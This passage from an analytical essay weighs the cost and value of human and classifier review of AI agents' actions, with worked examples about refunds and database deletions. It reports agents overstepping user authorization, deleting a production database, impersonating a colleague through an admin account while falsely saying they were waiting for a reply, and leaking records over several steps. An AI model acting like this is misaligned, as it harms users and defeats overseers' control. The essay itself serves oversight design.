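A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

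The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table was calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop.

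At a catch rate of 13.6%, the shop should stop reviewing $400 refunds. An unreviewed refund has an expected loss of $12, so a two-minute review averts $1.63 and costs $2. To pay for itself, the review would have to catch at least 16.7% of wrong refunds, which the testers managed only early in their sessions. The database deletion is still worth reviewing, because even a 5% catch rate averts $20 of its $400 expected loss.

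This calculation assumes a two-minute review, but someone clicking through prompts probably spends a few seconds on each. A ten-second glance costs 17 cents, which would be well worth it if the glance really averted $1.63. A company therefore has to measure how many wrong actions reviewers catch together with how long they spend on each review. Otherwise it may budget for two-minute reviews when its reviewers only glance at the prompts.

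With more than a thousand testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. How closely the test resembles real work is less clear. The testers were not protecting their own projects, and people may be more careful with files they would have to replace. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often harder to spot. Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the result while making that product the default. A payments clerk whose job is to check refunds might do much better than a programmer who wants to get back to programming.

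Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

### A classifier in place of the reviewer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the classifier's error rates as of March 2026. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. It let through 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. Because there were only 52 such cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%.

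The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks 8.5% of safe actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower stage then rechecks whatever the filter flagged, which reduces false blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which ten are wrong. The filter alone would stop about nine of the ten, along with 84 good actions. Both stages together would stop about eight wrong actions and four good ones. Using the filter alone would be better only if missing a wrong action did nearly 80 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

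In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed many more unauthorized actions.

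Clearer instructions can prevent many of these errors. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three coding agents, each with its own automated checker, on tasks such as deleting old files. Some requests left out a limit, such as deleting only the user's own files. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went too far, and stronger models did not reliably do better. For 132 of those 143 actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule the action broke.

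When Yang and colleagues added a statement of what the agent was allowed to change, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they blocked fewer good actions. The statements also made the agents less likely to err. When the agents repeated the tasks with them, none proposed an action that exceeded the limits in 384 runs. But the researchers took the limits from the test's answer key, and a busy user would probably leave some out.

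A company might have a person review the actions that the classifier allows. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. If the same rates applied to the database deletion, the classifier would reduce the expected loss from $400 to $44, and the tester's review would avert another $2.28, which barely covers the cost of a two-minute review. A careful reviewer who caught 60% of the remaining errors would avert about $26. This fits Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

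An automated reviewer can skip checks even though it doesn't get tired. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs drafted by another AI model. Each brief contained nine figures, and some had one planted error. The reviewer could look up the original figures one line at a time. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each error that reached the client as ten hours. Checking all nine lines therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

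When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer looked up nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, the reviewer checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above, in all of them. These choices roughly balanced checking time against losses from errors, but the reviewer neglected partial checks. A single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors. At a 5% error rate, the expected total of checking time and losses from errors would have been about 23 minutes with one lookup, compared with 27 with a full check and 30 with none.

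The reviewer was also easy to mislead about how much checking to do. When Lijo told it that 3% of drafts contained an error, though 30% did, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes' worth of errors. A warning that the drafter's record was unverified hardly helped, because in 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer repeated the warning and then checked nothing. It did correct every error that its lookups exposed. The experiment covered only one model, whose instructions stated how much time checks and errors would take, so other reviewers may behave differently. The results still give companies a reason to keep old estimates of p out of a reviewer's instructions.

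### Why people miss errors

People also search less thoroughly when they expect to find little, and they learn what to expect from the cases they see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people still distinguish targets about as well but demand more evidence before reporting one. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern. The size of the effect may differ for reviewing refunds, because judging a refund is different from searching an image.

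If people reviewing an agent's actions also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, the value of review falls faster than the error rate. Suppose a better agent reduces wrong refunds from 3% to 1%. If reviewers still catch 60% of them, each review prevents $2.40 in losses on average, which is more than the $2 it costs. If they catch only 40% because they rarely see an error, each review prevents $1.60, which is less than it costs.

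Adding reviewers may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Majority voting makes a group more accurate only if its members are usually right. If three reviewers each catch 13.6% of wrong actions independently, a majority catches only 5%. If any one of them can stop the action, they catch 35%, but the company pays for three reviews and the reviewers block more correct actions. People who share a bias also tend to miss the same errors, so 35% is optimistic.

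Repeated prompts make approval a habit. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only 1% were wrong. But many users have stopped reviewing altogether, and 62% have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, including some from users who had faced hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

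Reviewers also defer to work that looks finished. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to build small pieces of software with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke a requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet in the first round they fixed 10 of 36 such defects. When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not.

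A visible failure made these programmers more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, and only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they fit a broader finding. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people who had come to rely on direct answers from an AI system became worse at spotting even its obvious errors.

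An error that a reviewer notices but does nothing about shouldn't count towards the catch rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They noticed 44% of these errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% they revised when the AI was right.

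Sometimes the prompt doesn't contain enough information to reveal the error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* linked 31 of its 290 reports to uninformative prompts. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do, so studying the prompt longer won't reveal an error in the script.

### What raises the catch rate

Better evidence can help reviewers a great deal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to send a file to a company's auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the agent built the file from raw invoices, and the user had said to send only totals. In the study, 80 volunteers each saw one of four displays and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

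| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Good requests blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

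Suppose the shop's reviewers performed like this on refunds, with a false block costing $30 and a reviewer's time costing $1 a minute. After subtracting the cost of false blocks and time, review would be worth $2.70 per refund with the short description and $4.42 with the fullest display. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. All four catch rates would probably be lower in real work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe.

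Asking reviewers to approve fewer actions isn't enough by itself to solve fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. It proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. When a model approved eight of the harmless actions and left people to decide the other ten, they blocked 53.9%.

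A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They answered about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two thirds of those actions. An "ask" rule still depends on how well the person decides when the prompt appears. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so Yan's experiment doesn't show that cutting hundreds of prompts would be useless.

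People appear to look harder at plans than at single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. A rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error, because the user may prefer another approach. But one plan in ordinary language is probably easier to judge than 50 commands. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they set limits beforehand, plan jointly with agents, monitor the work and check it. But approving a plan can't catch a later departure from it. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database after an unexpected login problem, which no plan would have mentioned.

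A company can also plant errors among the real actions and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. Airport X-ray systems do this by adding images of weapons to the scans of passengers' bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with students who searched for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. The students found more of the real Ts when the experiment included extra displays that always contained a T and were followed by feedback. But the benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. A shop that plants refunds with wrong amounts therefore shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at noticing wrong recipients.

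Ordinary feedback can do harm when errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who learned the right answer after every case became more reluctant to report a target, because they were nearly always told that there was none. Feedback with a larger share of errors avoids this. Epping and colleagues studied a medical labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Workers missed fewer of these images when the share of cancerous images in their feedback was 50% instead of 20%. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers also improved after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 27.8% of hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, though practice may explain some of that gain.

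Planted errors have drawbacks and don't always work better than the alternatives. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people read each scan.

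Suppose the shop adds five planted errors to every 100 real refund requests, and its software cancels any planted refund a reviewer approves. Reviewing the planted requests at two minutes each would cost $10. The 100 real refunds carry $1,200 in expected losses, so raising the catch rate by ten percentage points would save $120. If reviewers also wrongly blocked two more good refunds in every hundred, that would cost $58, and the shop would gain about $52 after both costs. If they wrongly blocked four more, the shop would lose about $6.

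## Dividing a limited amount of reviewer time

The formula for the length of a review treats each action separately and assumes the company can buy as many minutes as it wants at a fixed price. On a given day, however, the company has only the reviewers who came to work. Their total time is the review budget, so the more of it they spend on refunds, the less they have for deletions.

The company loses the least when it spends each reviewer minute where it averts the most loss. Suppose another minute on a deletion would avert $10 and another minute on a refund would avert $4. Moving a minute from the refund to the deletion then saves $6. Further moves save less, because the deletion has fewer errors left to catch and the refund has more. The company should stop when another minute would avert the same loss on either. That amount is w, the price of a reviewer's minute.

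### One day with two reviewers

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions in a day: 9,000 database queries, 950 refunds and 50 database deletions, with the same chances of error and losses as before. Two reviewers work eight hours each, or 960 minutes between them, and catch 60% of errors in two minutes. Without review, the expected loss is

9,000 × $0.05 + 950 × $12 + 50 × $400 = $31,850

Deletions are only one action in 200, but they account for 63% of this loss.

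Splitting reviewer time evenly would give every action just under six seconds. Reviewers would catch about 4% of errors, leaving an expected loss of about $30,480.

The company can find the best division by raising w in the formula for review length until the reviews fit into the day. At w = $1, the formula gives each refund 3.7 minutes and each deletion 11.4, for a total of about 4,100 minutes. At w = $4.22, the total is 960 minutes.

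| Action | Minutes each | Total minutes | Errors caught | Loss without review | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 queries | None | 0 | None | $450 | $450 |
| 950 refunds | 0.6 | 548 | 23% | $11,400 | $8,750 |
| 50 deletions | 8.2 | 412 | 98% | $20,000 | $460 |
| All 10,000 | | 960 | | $31,850 | $9,660 |

After review, each refund and each deletion has the same expected loss, w/k, or $9.21. An action whose expected loss is below $9.21 before review gets none, so the queries run unchecked.

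Simpler ways of using the 960 minutes do worse. Checking only refunds, the type most likely to be wrong, would leave about $27,630. Checking only deletions would leave about $11,850, which is much closer to the best result, but reviewers would spend 19 minutes on each deletion and find almost nothing in the last ten.

The last minute of review each day averts about $4.22 in expected losses and costs $1 in wages, so the company should hire more reviewers. A third would cost $480 a day and reduce the expected loss by about $1,820. Hiring would remain worthwhile until the company had between eight and nine reviewers, when the last minute would avert only $1. Until it hires more, the company should value each minute at $4.22 when it decides what to review. A two-minute review of a refund uses $8.44 of time at that rate and averts $7.20, so it is too long, although a shorter one would still be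 worthwhile.

The best division doesn't depend much on the exact catch curve. Under the alternative curve from the earlier section, where errors get harder to find, it is 0.5 minutes for a refund and 9.4 for a deletion. A company that used the table's division under that curve would lose only about $40 a day more than it had to, though the total loss would be higher than under the original curve, at about $11,150.

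### Checking some refunds properly

Giving each refund 35 seconds makes sense only if reviewers start finding errors as soon as they open one. If they first need a minute to find the order and read the complaint, they would catch no errors in the 548 minutes spent on refunds, and they would lose a minute of useful checking on each deletion. The expected loss would be about $12,580.

With this start-up time, the company should review some refunds properly and skip the rest. The best review length, including the start-up, is the one that averts the most loss per minute. This is 2.8 minutes, which averts $6.75, or $2.41 a minute. A reviewer who stops just after the first minute averts almost nothing, while one who continues for ten minutes spends most of that time looking for the last few errors. If each deletion gets ten and a half minutes, there is time to review about 156 refunds, or one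 in six, and the expected loss falls to about $11,060.

False blocks are another reason to do fewer, longer reviews, if reviewers make them even at a glance. At the earlier rate, false blocks cost an average of $1.46 per refund reviewed, more than half of the $2.79 in losses that 35 seconds of checking prevents. Fatigue is also a reason to review fewer actions. Two people who glance at every refund and study every deletion each handle 500 actions a day. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were catching only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

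### Why the riskiest actions don't always come first

Reviewing actions in order of their chance of error can be the wrong approach, because some errors cost more than others. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows this with software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. In the paper's main scenario, missing a warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm costs three times as much as a review. If reviewers never err, a prediction that the river is safe deserves a check when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, while a prediction that the river is too warm deserves one only when that chance is above 33%.

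Yu and colleagues prove that reviewers who can check a limited number of cases should choose those with the largest expected savings, and stop early if the next review would cost more than it saves. Each additional case then saves no more than the one before. In the worked day, the first minute on a deletion averts about $147 in losses and the first minute on a refund about $4.40, so a company with fewer than 380 minutes should spend them all on deletions. The proof assumes that checking one case doesn't change the savings from another. That assumption would be false if one wrong refund led a reviewer to a software fault that had caused fifty more.

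A method that predicts errors better can still divide reviewer time worse. Yu and colleagues compared the predictor's own confidence with a more elaborate estimate based on six kinds of information. The elaborate estimate ranked errors slightly better (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), but it sent 44% of days to a reviewer, compared with 31% for confidence alone, and its total cost was 36% higher. Near the 1% threshold, small mistakes in the estimated risk produce many unnecessary reviews, and the estimate came from only 1,195 examples. The study covered one environmental task and used simulated reviewers.

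Some errors are easy to recognize but hard to fix. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore score each AI answer by multiplying the chance that it is wrong by how fixable the error is and how much it matters, then dividing by the cost of review. This is close to p × d × H / c, with fixability in place of the catch rate. They tested the score on 720 answers, half of them wrong, about financial tables and scientific claims, with enough reviewer time to check 144.

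Both ways of sorting were very good at finding errors. About 142 of the 144 answers selected by risk alone were wrong, as were all 144 selected by review value. But reviewers could have corrected about 102 of the errors selected by review value from the available evidence, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk. A wrong number is easy to replace if the right one is in the table, but an overstated conclusion may require someone to redo the analysis.

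Park and colleagues inserted the errors into the answers and set the weights by hand, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what to expect in real work. When they raised the two ratings behind the fixability score by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. Sorting by review value also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because many of them were hard to fix. For an agent's actions this would often be a mistake, since a reviewer who can't correct an action can still stop it. An unfixable deletion should rank high if a reviewer can recognize it as wrong and refuse it.

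### Waiting for a reviewer

The worked day keeps both reviewers busy for all 960 minutes. That isn't sustainable if actions arrive at random times and wait for approval. Reviewers can't use a quiet minute in the morning to check a refund that arrives in the afternoon, so a team without any slack falls further and further behind. Bartolucci and Vivo apply a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = (busy share / idle share) × variability factor × average review time

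The busy share is the fraction of their time that reviewers spend on reviews. The variability factor is (1 + V)/2, where V is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. It equals one half if every review takes the same amount of time.

In the worked day, the average review takes 58 seconds, but reviewing a deletion takes 14 times as long as reviewing a refund, and the variability factor is about 2. The model treats the two reviewers as one person working twice as fast, so an action waits about 4 minutes on average if they are busy 80% of the time, 18 minutes at 95%, and more than an hour and a half at 99%. If every review took 58 seconds, the waits would be a quarter as long. A few long reviews of deletions can therefore delay hundreds of customers who are waiting for refunds.

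These delays raise w, because a minute spent on one action holds up everything behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo work out how a fixed number of reviewers should respond. In one example, risky drafts become more common and the queue grows, so the lowest chance of error that justifies a check rises from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers then let more doubtful work through because that is the best response for a team that can't grow, not because anyone is tired or careless.

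The same team may also have to repair missed errors. If correcting a wrong refund takes reviewers 20 minutes at $4.22 a minute, H should include another $84 for each miss. In another example from Bartolucci and Vivo, AI drafting reduces the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but a few tasks come back for long repairs. Those repairs make people wait longer than they would if staff did all the work by hand, unless manual work would have kept the team busy more than about 76% of the time.

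Audits don't delay any actions, so reviewers can do them between approvals. Suppose the company requires advance approval only for deletions, which take eight minutes each to review, and reviewers spend the remaining time auditing refunds. Approvals then take up 42% of the day. If reviewers pause an audit whenever a deletion arrives, deletions wait less than a minute and a half on average, even though reviewers are always busy.

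### Weaker reviewers and fixed targets

How much review a company needs also depends on how well the agent's confidence predicts its errors. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence. The researchers then looked for the smallest share of verdicts that a company would have to send to reviewers to reach a chosen level of reliability, assuming that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right.

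Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better distinguished its right verdicts from its wrong ones. A company with 1,000 such cases a day would need 96 more reviews a day with GPT-5.4 than with Sonnet 5 to reach the same target.

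The results depended heavily on how accurate reviewers were assumed to be. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered that accuracy from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review, across all systems and targets, rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. In 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target, every case went to a reviewer. Some of the targets were above 80%, which these reviewers could never reach. But even at the 76% target, nine of the 16 systems needed full review, compared with one when reviewers were right 90% of the time.

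A company that minimizes cost would do the opposite. When d falls, p × d × H falls too, so fewer actions deserve review. A company with a fixed reliability target buys more review because each review works less well. The extra review may be unavoidable if a contract or regulator sets the target. Otherwise, the company should first ask whether the money would do more good if spent on better information for reviewers or a better agent.

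Review makes results worse when reviewers are wrong more often than the software on the cases they receive. In the river example from Yu and colleagues, reviewers had to be right about 93% of the time to avoid lowering overall accuracy. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered it from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

### Sorting actions into tiers

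Few companies will solve for w every day, so they can use the calculation to sort types of actions into tiers.

| Tier | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act freely | Even the first minute of review averts less than w | Database query |
| Audit a sample | Review is worthwhile for some actions, and the company can recover part of the loss | Refund |
| Approve first | A mistake does most of its harm at once | Database deletion |
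| Forbid | The cost of review and the remaining risk exceed the action's value | Deleting the only backup |

Whether the company should allow an action depends partly on how busy its reviewers are. For a deletion, review and the remaining risk together cost less than $14 when a minute of reviewer time is priced at $1, but about $44 when reviewers are busy and a minute is priced at $4.22. If deleting a database would save $40 in storage fees, the company should allow it in a quiet week and postpone it in a busy one.

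Using tiers gives up some of the benefit of the full calculation. Suppose reviewers spend eight minutes on each deletion and use the other 560 minutes to audit 280 refunds for two minutes each, recovering half of the money they find. The remaining expected loss is about $11,350, which is $1,690 more than with the best division. About $1,010 of that difference is due to audits recovering only half of the money. But no customer has to wait for a refund, so tiers may still be better for the company overall.

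Giving every action in a tier the same review time loses more money when the actions are very different. Suppose half of the refunds are for $50 and half for $750, so the average is still $400. If the company gives each refund 35 seconds, its expected loss is still $9,660. If it splits the tier in two, skipping the small refunds and giving each large one about 74 seconds, the expected loss falls to about $7,890, saving about $1,780 a day without additional reviewers. The company should still check a few small refunds at random to deter fraud.

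A simple rule can preserve most of the benefit of adjusting reviews as conditions change. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, simulated work with several specialized stages and limited human review. Reviewing a stage improved the skills of both the people and the AI, which changed where the next review would be most useful. Assigning reviews according to current skills produced better results than the best schedule fixed in advance, and a short priority rule that staff could understand kept almost all of that gain. For a shop, such a rule might be to review all waiting deletions, then the largest refunds, then a random few of the rest.

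### Tiers in Canada and Singapore

Canada's federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* before they use an automated decision system. This questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system is in.

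| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

A department deducts 15% from a system's risk score if it earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, and nothing if it earns less. For example, a system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it in Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 45% and moves it to Level II.

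Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the result of an Algorithmic Impact Assessment determines which safeguards a department must apply. Higher levels can require more human involvement in decisions and a more demanding peer review. According to a Government of Canada guide, systems at Levels II to IV must undergo peer review, with at least one expert at Levels II and III. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that manages employment insurance workload show a score of 30 points, or 18%, which put it in Level I, with no peer review or public notice required.

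The questionnaire asks about many of the things that determine error cost, including how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. But it adds points, whereas the review rule multiplies p by H. The 20 questions about impact are worth at most 52 points, or 31% of the total, so a system with the worst possible impact score and no other risk points would be in Level II, "moderate impact". Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which is correct, so a department that has never checked its data for bias could get a lower score than one that checked and found some.

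Canada gives one level to a whole system, which is reasonable for software that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision. For an agent that looks up orders, pays refunds and deletes databases, a single level would require either too much review of the lookups or too little of the deletions.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI advises organizations to limit what agents can do and to set checkpoints for human approval at particular steps in an agent's work. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced it on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to IMDA, the government agency that developed the framework, the checkpoints should cover steps such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Organizations should also audit their human oversight regularly, because people may trust a capable agent too readily.

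This framework fits agents better than Canada's questionnaire does, and it includes a check on the reviewers. But irreversibility is a poor reason to require approval when little is at stake. Fintech News Singapore gives payments as an example of irreversible actions that especially need approval. If the shop in the worked day required approval for every refund, it would again have only about 35 seconds to review each one. A company following the framework still needs to estimate p × H to decide which payments are worth stopping for approval.

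### Random audits and changing tiers

The random checks a company uses to estimate p also have to be thorough. Reviewers who spend 35 seconds on a refund catch 23% of errors, so their results would make refunds look four times safer than they are. If they instead spend ten minutes on each of ten random refunds a day, they will have examined 400 in 40 working days. In the earlier example, an audit of that size was enough to show that refunds deserved a two-minute review at $1 a minute. The reviewers' time is worth about $420 a day at the current w, though the checks also catch errors worth about $120 a day.

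Auditing queries for the same purpose would be a waste. A wrong query loses the company $5, and an action deserves review only if its expected loss is at least $9.21. Even if every query were wrong, the company should leave them unchecked, so it doesn't need a precise error rate. It would learn more by looking for queries that could do greater harm, such as those that read confidential files.

The company can use the same audits to measure its reviewers' accuracy. Re-examining random samples of the actions they approved and the actions they stopped shows how many errors they miss and how many good actions they block. Yu and colleagues likewise recommend estimating reviewers' accuracy from audited decisions instead of assuming that reviewers are always right.

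A company should move an action to a lower tier of review only when the evidence leaves a margin for error. Chatrath and colleagues chose their review thresholds using half of the cases and tested them on the other half. Only 46% of the policies met the target with statistical confidence on the new cases when the researchers aimed exactly at it, compared with 95% when they aimed five percentage points higher. A company should therefore move refunds, for example, from approval to audit only if the move would still make sense at the upper end of the range for p.

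Reducing the harm an error can do is often a quicker way to justify lighter review. If the company backs up every database, the expected loss from a deletion falls from $400 to $40. The best review time for a deletion then drops from 8.2 minutes to 3.5, and the time for each refund rises from 35 seconds to 50. The day's expected loss falls by about $1,000, to $8,660.

After a change of model, tools or customers, the company should review actions more closely until it has audited again. Chatrath and colleagues would rerun the tests after any such change, but would recalculate from the existing records if only the target or the cost of review had changed. Canada requires departments to update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. It suggests more frequent updates for systems that handle large volumes or are in Levels III and IV.

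Moving an action to a stricter tier achieves little if the company doesn't add reviewers. Suppose a new model doubles the share of wrong refunds to 6%. With the same 960 minutes, the best review time per refund rises only from 35 seconds to 39, because the extra time has to come from reviewing deletions. The expected loss rises to about $18,200 a day, and w rises to about $8.15. The company would do better to hire more reviewers, or to return to the old model until it fixes the new one.

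## Where agents differ from the decisions courts had in mind

Ending Eldridge's benefits did not change the facts of the next claimant's case, so the Court could work out what a hearing was worth by looking at one decision at a time. An agent's actions often depend on one another. For example, an agent might read a record, write a message based on it, and act on the reply. A mistake in the first step can make all the later ones wrong, and several steps that are harmless on their own can add up to a harmful result.

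### Steps that build on one another

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company. Its task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was using an administrator's account on the company chat. It renamed that account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The new name and the message were the only changes it made to its environment. A reviewer who saw either one alone might well have approved it.

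Wang and colleagues had an AI model trace the first mistake in 95 failed runs. The median mistake came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In a 50-step run, that would mean a mistake around step 9 and no visible failure for more than 30 steps after it. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. Restoring the agent's own state to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

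Harm can also come from a combination of steps. An agent might copy customer records into a test folder and later send that folder to a supplier. Each step is allowed, but together they leak the records. In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 716 tasks designed to expose unsafe behaviour in realistic software projects. Excluding runs in which the model achieved nothing useful and did no harm, an average of 21% involved harm from a series of individually plausible actions. The share was 33% for tasks about unauthorized access and 8% for tasks about destroying files. Checking actions one by one is therefore better suited to stopping deletions than leaks.

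The review rule can handle a mistake that spreads if H includes the harm from later actions that depend on the one under review. The database query in the earlier examples never deserved review because it had only a 1% chance of wasting $5. Suppose the agent uses the result of one query to set 40 refunds, and a wrong result makes each refund $40 too high. H is then about $1,600. At the same 1% chance of error, the expected loss is $16, and the query deserves more than four minutes of review. If the company can't tell in advance which queries will matter this much, it can check the first refund before the agent pays the other 39.

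### How much to review when errors spread

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a simple model of this problem. Let a be the share of actions that an agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm of one unreviewed action, which is p × H. The average cost per action is

c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

The first term is the cost of review. The second is the harm from unreviewed actions, which rises faster than a because errors spread through other unreviewed actions. β measures how strongly errors spread. If β is zero, the company should review all actions or none, as under the simple rule.

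Leaving slightly more actions unreviewed saves c for each one and adds h × (1 + 2βa) in harm. The cost is lowest where these are equal, at

a = (c − h) / (2βh)

The table applies this formula with β at 1.5, the value used in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and a review cost of $2.

| Expected harm (h) | As a share of review cost | Best share left unreviewed | Cost per action at that share | Cost if nothing is reviewed |
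|---|---|---|---|---|
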